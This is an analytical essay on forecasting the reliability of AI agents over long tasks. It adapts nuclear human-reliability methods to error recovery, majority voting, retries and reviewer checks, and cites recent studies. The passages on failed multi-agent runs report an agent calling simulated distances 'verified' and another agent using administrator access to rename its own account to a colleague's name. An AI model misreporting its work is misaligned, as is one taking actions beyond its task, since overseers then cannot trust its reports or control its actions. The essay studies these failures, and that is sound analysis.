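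The handbook's calibration example also contains a recovery factor. The technician sets up his test equipment wrongly 1% of the time but miscalibrates all three instruments only 0.1% of the time, because nine times in ten he becomes suspicious when the second one also seems to need adjusting. Nobody inspects his work, so the recovery depends entirely on his noticing this odd pattern, which he couldn't do with only one instrument to calibrate.

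Swain and Guttmann assume that a suspicious technician always finds the fault. They mention that he might recheck the equipment and wrongly conclude that it was fine, but they judge the chance insignificant. If 20% of rechecks ended that way, the probability of spoiling all three would be 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.0028, nearly three times the 0.001 under their assumption.

A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same repairs twice. Suppose an agent errs on 5% of steps and repairs four out of five of those errors, which leaves 1% of steps wrong. A reviewer who looks only at the finished files will measure the 1%. If the forecaster then multiplies that 1% by a recovery factor of 0.2, the forecast chance of success over 100 steps wrongly rises from 37% to 82%.

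### Noticing in time and acting in time

Whitehead (1987), in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, splits recovery into a diagnosis phase, in which the crew realises what is wrong and chooses a remedy, and an action phase, in which the crew carries it out. If the two phases fail independently with probabilities D and A, recovery fails with probability D + A − DA, as in any two-part series system.

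In Whitehead's example, a motor-driven valve fails to open, so emergency water can't reach the reactor. Someone can still open the valve with a hand crank, but has to do so within 80 minutes. If reaching the valve and turning the crank takes 20 minutes, the crew has 60 minutes to diagnose the problem. He estimated the chance of a late diagnosis from how long crews took in simulator drills.

If the diagnosis comes too late 10% of the time and the action fails 5% of the time, recovery fails 14.5% of the time, and the probability of this accident falls from 1.65 in a million to about 0.24 in a million. The 10%, the 5% and the 20 minutes are invented.

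An agent with a fixed budget has the same kind of deadline. If it has 40 tool calls left and a repair takes 15, it must notice the error within the next 25. A recovery rate measured without a limit on tool calls will overstate how often this agent recovers.

Whitehead considers giving credit for two recovery actions in one accident if completely separate groups of people attempt them, or if they occur an hour or two apart. He also asks how clearly the plant's instruments indicate the need for each action. This matters for agents too, because some errors produce an error message and others give no signal.

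### A check after every step

Some agent systems check each step before starting the next. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes such a check with four probabilities:

- The catch rate, c, is the chance that the check flags a wrong step.
- The fix rate, r, is the chance that the agent repairs a wrong step after the check flags it.
- The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that the check flags a correct step.
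- The breakage rate, b, is the chance that the agent spoils a correct step while responding to a false alarm.

Let p be the chance that the agent gets a step right at first. The step can end up right in two ways. Either it was right and the agent didn't spoil it, which has probability p(1 − fb), or it was wrong and the agent repaired it after a flag, which has probability (1 − p)cr. Adding these gives the effective step reliability:

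p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

If steps and checks are independent, n steps all end up right with probability (p′)ⁿ. When false alarms do no damage, checking reduces the probability that a step ends up wrong from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − cr), so 1 − cr is THERP's recovery factor. At the same success rate, an agent that repairs 90% of its errors can do jobs about ten times as long, while one that repairs 15% can do jobs about 18% longer.

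Checking does harm when pfb exceeds (1 − p)cr. The next table uses c = 0.2, r = 0.75, f = 0.01 and b = 0.2.

| Step reliability without the check | Step reliability with the check | 100 steps without the check | 100 steps with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 98.95% | 37% | 35% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 90% | 75% |

This check helps agents whose step reliability is below about 98.7% and harms those above it. A very reliable agent makes few errors for the check to catch, but each of its correct steps carries the same small risk of a damaging false alarm. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a check will help a new model because it helped the model's predecessor.

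The catch and fix rates in the table come from Dastidar's tests of Leni, an AI business analyst made by his own company. After Leni edits a spreadsheet, separate software recalculates the formulas and a small model compares the results with the user's request. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the check caught about 20% of failures, and the system repaired about 75% of those.

The system's success rate was 89.75% without the check. With the check, the formula predicts 0.8975 + (0.1025 × 0.2 × 0.75), or 91.3%, and the actual rate was 91.25%. The close match is weak evidence for the formula because c and r came from the same tests. The rates also describe whole spreadsheet tasks, so they may be wrong for single steps.

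The check turned only six failures into successes. Leni's tools, prompts and other scaffolding accounted for another 38 successes over the bare model's published score.

Dastidar observed no case in which a false alarm led the system to spoil correct work. If that covers all 359 spreadsheets that were right before the check, the 95% upper bound on fb is about 0.8%. At that rate, the check would still help Leni but would harm an agent that was already right 99% of the time.

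Dastidar also argues that such a check becomes more valuable as tasks get longer. The ratio of the success rate with the check to the rate without it does keep growing, but the gain in percentage points eventually shrinks because very long runs rarely succeed even with the check. With p = 0.95, cr = 0.15 and no false alarms, the check raises success from 60% to 65% at 10 steps, from 36% to 42% at 20 steps, and from 0.6% to 1.3% at 100 steps.

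### Errors that stay for several steps

The formula assumes the agent repairs an error immediately or never. In practice, a wrong value can stay in a file for a while before the agent finds it or the job fails because of it. A simple model of this is a three-state chain in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed.

Suppose a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Without any recovery, the run is still clean after 100 steps with probability 0.97^100, or 4.8%. It is contaminated but hasn't yet failed with probability:

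0.03 × (0.97^100 − 0.95^100) / (0.97 − 0.95)

This is the total probability of the cases in which contamination starts at some step and lasts to the end without causing failure. It equals 6.2%, so the run survives 100 steps 11% of the time.

Now suppose the agent also has a 25% chance per step of removing the contamination. A contaminated run then stays contaminated 70% of the time. If C and D are the chances that the run is clean and contaminated, one step changes them to:

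new C = 0.97C + 0.25D

new D = 0.03C + 0.70D

Starting from C = 1 and D = 0 and repeating this 100 times gives C = 58% and D = 6%. The chance of survival is therefore 64%, compared with 11% without recovery. Other recovery rates give:

| Chance of recovery per step | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 5% |
| 5% | 31% | 23% |
| 25% | 64% | 58% |
| 50% | 77% | 73% |

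The last column is the better forecast when the finished work must contain no errors, because a run can reach the end with an uncorrected error and produce a wrong result.

The chain also has a recovery factor. At a recovery rate of 25%, each contamination leads to failure with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or one in six, if the run continues long enough. Doubling the recovery rate to 50% lowers this to one in eleven.

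A single recovery rate can be misleading if some errors are much easier to notice than others. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, a 2026 paper, uses separate rates for syntactic and semantic errors. A syntactic error, such as a malformed command, makes the software return an error message, while a semantic error, such as a valid command that changes the wrong record, runs without any warning.

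Suppose half of the contaminations in the example are visible, with a 50% chance of recovery per step, and the agent never notices the other half. The average recovery rate for a new error is still 25%, but survival at 100 steps is 28% instead of 64%, and only 20% of runs are clean. Survival is lower because the errors the agent never notices remain until they cause a failure or the run ends.

In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, contamination lowers accuracy on later steps instead of ending the run. This makes the recovery rate hard to estimate, because mild contamination that lasts a long time can reduce average accuracy as much as severe contamination that the agent soon removes. The paper reports how strongly its estimates of severity and recovery are correlated, so readers can tell whether the data can distinguish the two.

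*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a larger chain to records of agent runs. The chain ends in either success or fatal failure, and the model gives the probability that it ends in success. A chain of this kind assumes that an old error is as easy to repair as a new one, unless the analyst adds states for errors of different ages.

### How often agents recover from their own errors

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *When to Intervene?* They collected 1,259 runs in which agents browsed the web, edited documents or worked across several desktop applications. Two AI models independently marked the errors and the points at which agents resolved them, and three researchers checked every annotation. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help.

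| Tasks | Model | Share of errors recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop and browser | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% |
| Desktop and browser | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% |
| Desktop and browser | Kimi K2.5 | 61% |
| Web only | GPT-5 | 33% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also recovered about 21 percentage points more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks where all three desktop models had made errors, so easier tasks don't explain the whole difference. All four models are older than the leading models of autumn 2026, whose recovery rates could be quite different. The web result comes from a different agent design, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse at recovery than the other models.

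Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps for desktop tasks and three for web tasks, although the slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps respectively. When agents showed signs of recognising an error, they typically recognised it after about one step. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no such sign and resolved the error by carrying on with the task.

These times don't fit a constant recovery rate. At 25% per step, only about 6% of errors would remain after ten steps, but agents never recovered from 45% of the errors in desktop tasks. Some of those errors probably happened too close to the end of the run for the agent to repair them. Even so, a forecaster would do better to separate errors that the agent repairs quickly from errors that it probably won't repair at all.

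Agents also succeeded more often when they recovered from every error. Among 727 runs that contained errors, they completed the task in 60% of runs where they recovered from all of them, 18% where they recovered from some, and 21% where they recovered from none. Duan and colleagues suggest that recovery helps agents complete tasks, which is plausible, but easy tasks would also make both recovery and completion more likely.

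The 21% shows that an unrepaired error doesn't always ruin the task. Even when agents recovered from every marked error, they failed 40% of the tasks. The annotators may have missed silent errors in those runs, and if so, the true recovery rate is below 52%.

After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type and 48% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues interpret this as learning during the run. But the comparison only includes errors that follow a recovery, so the same-type errors may mostly be of types that are easy to repair.

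They also tried to predict, when an error occurred, whether the agent would recover. Their method identified 59% to 75% of the errors that agents left unresolved, depending on the model, and roughly 30% of its warnings were wrong. A person who intervened at every warning would miss many lasting errors and interrupt some agents that would have recovered.

Other computer-use benchmarks test recovery on purpose. One is GUI-RobustEval, cited by Duan and colleagues, which provides executable test cases for graphical interfaces. A forecaster can use such cases to compare how agents recover from the same errors, but still needs natural runs to measure how often each kind of error occurs.

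Wang and colleagues report much bleaker results from 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of the runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the final failure, but in 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. The agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent checking distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

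The agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the fault, and none removed all of it. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the problem returned in another form. Swain and Guttmann thought this failure was negligible for their suspicious technician.

We can't estimate a recovery rate from these figures, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. Suppose 1,000 runs each contain one serious error, and the agents repair 900 of them and succeed. The 100 failed runs would contain no successful repairs, even though the recovery rate was 90%. The AI model that annotated the runs also had hindsight, so it may have recognised contrary evidence more easily than an agent could during the run.

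The study is more useful for showing why repairs fail. The annotations suggest that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

An agent also needs enough context to see that something is wrong. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the solution strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places on a line in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In one set-up, a fresh model call made each move and saw only the current position. The model couldn't be misled by earlier errors in the conversation, but it also couldn't tell whether a previous move had been wrong.

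Most moves rarely went wrong in this set-up, but in larger puzzles OpenAI's o4-mini failed on a few moves more than half the time. It solved 14% of puzzles with n = 11 and none with n = 12 or 13.

LEAD first prompts the model for the same move several times. If the answers disagree, the model works out eight moves in a row, so it can notice when a bad move leads to a contradiction. LEAD then takes a vote among overlapping sequences. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with n = 13, which take 195 moves. Some of the improvement came from the voting, so it doesn't measure recovery alone.

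Looking ahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy moves and more accurate on the hardest ones. The formula for checking each step has the same trade-off, since a correction procedure can spoil correct work. LEAD limits this damage by looking ahead only when the first answers disagree.

### Irreversible actions and unsafe retries

Once an agent has done something it can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, the recovery factor is 1. Any credit has to come from noticing the error before the action.

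Suppose an agent misreads a request and has a 25% chance of noticing at each step. If it emails a customer after three steps, there is a 0.75³, or 42%, chance that it hasn't noticed by then. A forecaster who counted corrections made after the email as recoveries would give the agent far too much credit. Even an agent that usually recovers within two steps can't recover in time if the mistaken step is sending the email.

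Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the account's name back.

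Restoring an agent can cause new errors. Wang and colleagues warn that, under current systems for saving and restoring agents, an agent may repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching an identifier to each request, so the receiving service can ignore duplicates. But an agent may word the request differently the second time, and an identifier based on the original wording may then fail to match. The 95 runs by Wang and colleagues can't show how often this happens, because the agents almost never interacted with outside systems.

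Retries are risky for the same reason. Suppose 2% of an agent's payment requests end without a reply, but 70% of those payments have gone through. If the agent never retries, 0.6% of payments are missing. If it always retries and the second request always works, no payments are missing but 1.4% go out twice. Retrying more than doubles the share of payments that are wrong, so its recovery credit is negative.

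Let s be the share of unanswered requests that succeeded, and suppose a duplicate payment is k times as costly as a missing one. Retrying is worthwhile only if 1 − s is greater than ks. If a duplicate is ten times as costly, s must be below 1/11, or about 9%.

An agent can avoid most of this risk by checking whether the first payment went through before sending another. If the check is right 99% of the time, only 0.02% of payments will be missing or duplicated.

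## Giving credit for repeated attempts, votes and second checkers

An agent can often repeat a step with little extra effort. A system can collect several answers and take the most common one, retry until a test passes, or have a second system review the first one's work. Each method puts attempts or checks in parallel, so the step goes wrong only if enough of them fail together. If errors are independent, this quickly becomes very unlikely as more are added. Engineers heavily discount estimates that assume independence, because copies of the same thing tend to fail for the same reasons.

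### The beta-factor model

Suppose an agent answers each step five times, each answer is wrong 5% of the time, and the system takes a majority vote. Treat answers as simply right or wrong, so the vote fails if at least three are wrong. If errors are independent, the probability of this is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.0012

Redundant pumps may fail together because they share a power supply, a manufacturing defect or a careless maintenance crew. The beta-factor model represents these common-cause failures with a single number, β, the fraction of each pump's failures that affect all the pumps at once. It treats the remaining failures as independent.

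If β is 0.1, the 5% error rate consists of 0.5% shared errors and 4.5% separate ones. The separate errors alone make the vote fail 0.085% of the time, so the total probability that the vote fails is 0.005 + (0.995 × 0.00085), or 0.58%.

| Answers per step | Share of errors common to all | Error probability per step | All-correct probability, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 5% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.12% | 89% |
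| 5 | 10% | 0.58% | 56% |
| 13 | 0 | 0.0001% | 99.99% |
| 13 | 10% | 0.50% | 61% |

The error probability can't fall below β times that of a single answer, however many answers the system collects. With five answers, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the all-correct probability from 56% to 70%. Adding eight more answers instead raises it only to 61%.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause affects either every copy or none. It can't represent a misleading instruction that causes three out of five answers to be wrong, which is enough to make the majority wrong.

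### Human checkers in THERP

Swain and Guttmann call one person's checking of another's work human redundancy. The final THERP handbook estimates how often the checker misses an error:

| Kind of check | Chance of missing the error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with written materials | 10% |
| Routine check without written materials | 20% |
| Special one-off check, where something has alerted the checker | 5% |
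| Check that requires active work, such as taking a measurement | 1% |
| Second checker on a routine task | 50% |

Each estimate has an error factor of 5, so the 10% could plausibly be anything from 2% to 50%.

The handbook treats the worker's and checker's errors as dependent. A checker who trusts the worker expects to find no errors, and people tend to see what they expect. The worker may also take less care if he knows someone will check the work.

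If a worker errs 1% of the time, one routine check with written materials leaves an error in 0.1% of jobs, and a second check leaves one in 0.05%. If the checkers were independent, the second check would reduce this to 0.01%. The first checker misses 10% of errors, and the second misses 50% of those that remain. In THERP's dependence equation, this increase corresponds to a degree of dependence of 0.44, close to the "high" level. The handbook gives no credit for a third checker.

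### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers hoped to avoid this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Redundancy had worked for hardware, where parts wear out more or less independently. But software fails because of design faults, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that these are not necessarily independent.

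Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why it usually won't. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure probability of a single program. Two programs written in complete isolation both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs they fail together with probability:

E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

If two programs each fail on a random input with probability p, and their failures are independent, both fail with probability p². When some inputs are harder than others, the probability is higher, because the variance in difficulty across inputs is added to p². This happens even without contact, common training or copied code.

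Suppose each program fails on 1% of attempts at nine tenths of the inputs and on 41% of attempts at the remaining, harder tenth, which averages 5%. Two programs then fail together 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. A five-way vote is wrong 3.3% of the time, so it removes only a third of the errors, and nearly all the remaining errors are on the hard inputs. Voting would increase the error rate on any input where programs failed more than half the time. If they failed 60% of the time, a five-way vote would fail 68% of the time.

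(Differences in difficulty between tasks made long error-free runs more common than the pooled forecast. In a vote they do the reverse, because a vote needs failures to be spread out.)

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million random ones. The versions failed on the same inputs so often that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

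*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used the original specification with 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 cases. In the million-case test, 429 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

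Many of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake, which using different programming languages did not prevent. The specification in effect requires the smallest circle that contains three points, but programs in all three languages calculated the circle that passes through the points, which can be larger.

Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs in a million, and the average three-program vote failed on 131. Much of the benefit came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the average program would have failed on about 173 inputs in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the average vote would have failed on less than one input in a million.

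### One model or several

Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies directly to repeated answers from one model. For any given step, samples drawn separately from the same prompt are independent, like the work of programmers in separate rooms. But some steps are much harder for the model than others, so over a whole procedure its wrong answers cluster on the hard steps. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, makes the answers more varied but doesn't make a misleading step clearer.

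Different models might do better. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs produced by different methods. If A and B have failure probabilities θ_A and θ_B on each input, they fail together with probability:

E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be zero or negative. In the example above, if the two methods had no hard inputs in common, both programs would fail together only 0.09% of the time, less often than if their failures were independent. So when using two models, it is important to know whether the same steps are hard for both.

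In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among the rest. A vote counted as successful only if the majority passed every test for the problem.

| Programs in the vote | Average success | Share of the gain expected under independence |
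|---|---|---|
| One | 88% | |
| Three | 90% | 43% |
| Five | 91% | 44% |
| Five, all from one model | 94% | 24% |

The last row has the highest success rate and the lowest benefit from voting. This is probably because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests, so they account for more of the single-model groups. The high success rate therefore doesn't show that using one model makes votes more reliable.

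Changing the model had the most effect on whether programs failed together, changing the language had a little, and changing the prompt had almost none. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a second opinion would be most useful. Nogueira and colleagues used mostly small or older models and excluded very easy and very hard problems, so their percentages may not apply to current agents.

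Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices. Accurate models agreed on their errors more than inaccurate ones did, even when they came from different companies.

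The 60% applies only when both models are wrong and doesn't measure how often that happens, so it isn't a value of β for the beta-factor model. A forecaster needs both numbers. With three models, two matching wrong answers outvote a right one, while two different wrong answers produce a three-way split, which the system can at least detect.

### Two systems that vote on every step

Two recent papers propose breaking long work into small steps and voting on each. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, describe a system by the AI company Lyzr for office work. Six Sigma is a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million opportunities, which they claim to have reached. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to a puzzle.

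| | Six Sigma Agent | Million-step run |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Invoices, support tickets and contracts | Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks |
| Votes per step | 5, rising to 13 if contested | Until one answer leads by 3 |
| Headline result | 3.4 errors per million actions | 1,048,575 steps without an error |
| Basis for the result | Binomial formula, with a 5% error rate per answer | A complete run |

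An appendix to the Six Sigma paper says its defect figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", so they were calculated rather than counted. To show by counting that the error rate was below 3.4 per million, Patel and colleagues would have needed roughly 880,000 actions without an error. The calculation is also incorrect, because the formula gives about 1.0 per million for 13 independent answers with a 5% error rate. Nor does the system always collect 13 answers. If four or five of the first five agree on the same wrong answer, the result doesn't look contested, so the system collects no more. Even if the answers are independent, this alone could happen about 30 times per million.

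The reported votes don't fit the assumption very well either. Five independent answers with a 5% error rate would split three to two in about 2% of actions, but Patel and colleagues report contested votes in about 11%. The comparison is loose, because in one of their examples a four-to-one vote also triggered more answers. Still, one would expect frequent disagreement if some actions were much harder than others.

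The paper does consider correlated errors. It reports a correlation of 0.42 between answers from one model, 0.18 after varying the temperature, and 0.08 between different model families. Its formula for the effect is close to the beta-factor model, with the correlation ρ in place of β:

error probability = ρp + (1 − ρ) × (error probability under independence)

With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the first term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. That is more than a thousand times the headline figure, and it limits the probability of getting 100 actions all correct to about 67%.

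Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but they rearranged the formula incorrectly. Solved correctly for 13 answers, it allows a correlation of about 0.00005. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment could justify assuming independence at extreme levels of reliability. It's also hard to imagine an experiment that would establish a correlation as small as 0.00005.

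(There is a simpler slip in the paper's forecast for long workflows. At 3.4 errors per million, a system could complete about 294 actions with 99.9% reliability, not 294,000.)

Meyerson and colleagues have much better evidence, because they ran the whole task. They used the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each call gave GPT-4.1 mini the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned one move and the new position. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead.

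If an answer is right with probability p, and every wrong answer is the same, an answer k votes ahead is right with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With an error rate of 0.1% per answer, a lead of two would give a 35% chance of completing all the steps correctly, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long procedures need few extra votes. This rule is also more economical than a fixed panel. For answers that are wrong 5% of the time, a lead of three takes 3.3 votes on average and leaves an error probability of 0.015%, compared with 0.12% for five votes. (These figures assume independence again, and shared errors would set the same floor as before.)

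Meyerson and colleagues checked for dependence between errors by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. But at an error rate of around one in 1,000, each run would have contained only about ten errors, too few to rule out a modest fraction being shared between runs. The full run did show some dependence. The first two answers were both wrong on more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting.

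They reduced the problem by discarding any reply that was too long or in the wrong format, instead of trying to extract an answer from it. Such replies were often a sign that the model had become confused. Discarding a reply lost little work, because each covered only one move.

Success on this puzzle may not carry over to other work. Every step is of the same kind, the prompt contains the whole strategy and everything the model needs to know about the position, and answers can be compared by exact match. Meyerson and colleagues also knew the right move in every position, so they could measure the error rate beforehand. They say they tested execution, not the ability to work out a plan.

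The method also needs the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. If the model had been wrong 60% of the time at one of the million steps, and its wrong answers had agreed, voting would have picked the right answer there only 23% of the time. Requiring a larger lead would have lowered that figure further. A procedure with varied steps may well contain a few like this, such as one with an ambiguous request that the model usually misreads.

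### Where to put the vote

Voting on each small step has an advantage over voting on finished work. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of error, so a 100-step run is fully correct 37% of the time. If five runs vote on the final result, a majority is right only 26% of the time, which is worse than a single run, though the most common answer may still be right if the wrong results all differ. Taking a majority of five votes at every step would make the whole procedure correct 99.9% of the time.

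Voting on individual steps works only if the answers can be compared. Two agents fixing the same program may both make good edits that have no lines in common, so software has to check whether the edits are equivalent, and that check can be wrong. The agents may also have chosen different plans, so there is no common step to vote on. The forecaster can then compare the agents at milestones, such as whether each has identified the same cause of a fault.

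Before giving credit for a vote, the forecaster should count how often the majority is wrong on a sample of real steps, instead of calculating it from the error rate of one answer. For the five-answer system, 2,000 different steps would produce about two wrong majorities if errors were independent and about 12 if a tenth of them were shared. Repeating the vote many times on a few steps would miss the rare step where the model is consistently wrong.

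### Retrying until a test passes

A vote needs most answers to be right, but a retry needs only one right answer and a test that can recognise it. If an attempt is right with probability p, right attempts always pass, and wrong ones pass with probability f, then the first attempt to pass is right with probability:

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Chance that an attempt is right | Test passes 10% of wrong attempts | Test passes 1% of wrong attempts |
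|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

A test that sometimes accepts wrong work does the most harm on hard steps, where the agent makes many wrong attempts and each one can pass. Allowing more retries raises the chance that some attempt passes, but not the chance that the accepted attempt is correct.

In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, all 48 programs had passed 200 tests, yet 21 failed at least once in the next million. The worst program failed on 1% of inputs, and a program with that failure rate passes 200 random tests about 12% of the time. If an agent writes its own tests, f may be much higher, because the same misreading of the request can affect both the tests and the work.

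Even with a perfect test for right answers, repeated attempts may help less than the average success rate suggests. If every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts produce at least one right answer 87.5% of the time. But suppose the agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, never on another third, and half the time on the rest, much as GPT-5 did near its time horizon. Its average success rate is still 50%, but three attempts succeed on only 62.5% of tasks. Each attempt also has to start from a clean state, which rules out retrying actions like unverified payments.

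### Review by a second system

A forecaster gives credit for a reviewer through the reviewer's recovery factor, which has to be measured on errors made by the worker being reviewed. The reviewer's own accuracy on the same kind of step can be a very misleading substitute.

A reviewer can check a worker by answering each question itself and accepting the worker's answer if the two match. If both are wrong 5% of the time, each question has three wrong options, and their errors are independent, the reviewer accepts 0.05 × 1/3, or 1.7%, of the worker's wrong answers. If instead the reviewer is wrong on half the questions the worker gets wrong, and their wrong answers match 60% of the time (the average on the first leaderboard studied by Kim and colleagues), it accepts 30% of them. Assuming the system corrects every error the reviewer rejects and leaves correct work unchanged, the probability of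 getting all 100 steps of a procedure right is then 22%, compared with 92% if the errors were independent.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated less accurate models because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and some graders especially overrated models from their own company. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A weaker reviewer may therefore raise many false alarms about a strong worker's output.

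A forecaster who combines methods should not give full credit to each. In the five-answer example with β = 0.1, all five answers share about 86% of the errors that survive the vote. A reviewer based on the same model might catch 90% of that model's ordinary errors and still miss most of the shared ones. The forecaster therefore has to measure the reviewer's miss rate on work that has already been through the vote.

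THERP assigns its lowest miss rate for these checks, 1%, to a checker who takes a measurement instead of just watching someone else work. An agent's reviewer can do something similar by recalculating a total from the original invoices or restoring a backup to see whether it works. This gives the reviewer evidence the agent didn't produce, which is probably more useful than a second opinion on the same text.

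## Checking whether the forecast can be trusted

Forecasts that give credit for checks and reviewers soon reach very low error probabilities. Suppose an agent gets a step wrong 1% of the time, its own check misses 10% of those errors, a reviewer misses 5% of what remains, and a final test misses 2% of the rest. Multiplying these rates gives one uncaught error per million steps. But if an ambiguous request causes an error that gets past all three checks in one step out of 2,000, the true probability of an uncaught error is about 500 times the forecast.

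Reactor analysts have the same problem. They have set limits on how low a product of human error probabilities should go and tested their predictions on real crews.

### Minimum joint probabilities

Swain and Guttmann wrote that a very low joint probability "should be suspect" when it is for one person's errors on two related tasks, or for a worker's error and a checker's failure to catch it. They told analysts to reconsider the level of dependence in such cases.

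The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2005) sets minimum error probabilities for a rough first analysis. Errors made before an accident, for example during maintenance, should each have a probability of at least 0.01, and any combination of them in one accident sequence should have a joint probability of at least 0.005. For errors made while responding to an accident, the minimums are generally 0.1 and 0.05. Each joint minimum is half the single one, which amounts to assuming high dependence between the errors.

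These limits keep dangerous sequences in the model. Analysts usually drop any sequence whose probability falls below a threshold. Multiplying the probabilities of three errors at 0.01 each gives one in a million, so analysts could drop the sequence before checking whether the errors are independent.

After a detailed analysis, the NRC suggests a minimum probability of about 0.00001 for all the human errors in a response combined, unless the analyst can justify a lower figure. It suggests a minimum because an unlisted cause, such as an operator's heart attack, could make all the actions fail together. SPAR-H's guidance uses the same argument for a single error.

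Real accidents involve many things that analysts leave out. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) cites a review of 35 events at nuclear plants, most of which included 6 to 12 small failures that weren't significant individually. In another event, a worker bumped a circuit breaker and cut power to some instruments while the crew was dealing with a different problem. Risk models usually omit distractions like this, and treat a valve as either fully open or fully closed.

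But Presley and colleagues also give good reasons not to apply a minimum automatically. Some later guidance lowered the minimum to one in a million, which suggests that the exact value is arbitrary. A minimum can also hide real differences, because a sequence with five chances of recovery may get the same probability as one with two. It also gives the plant no information about how to improve. Presley and colleagues think the NRC may have meant the minimum as a prompt to look for missed dependence, although many analysts have read it as an absolute limit.

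Setting a minimum joint human error probability can also count the same cause twice. Suppose two sequences begin with the same equipment failure, and the analyst raises the probability in each to the minimum of 0.00001. The model adds them to get 0.00002. If the minimum represents the chance that one operator has a heart attack, which would cause the errors in both sequences, the total should still be 0.00001.

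The double counting could be much worse for an agent with a long procedure. A minimum error probability of 0.1% on each of 100 steps implies that 9.5% of jobs go wrong. If the minimum covers a service outage that ruins one job in 1,000, it should add only 0.1 percentage points to the job failure rate. The forecaster should therefore usually add one branch for "other causes" to the whole job instead of setting a minimum for every step.

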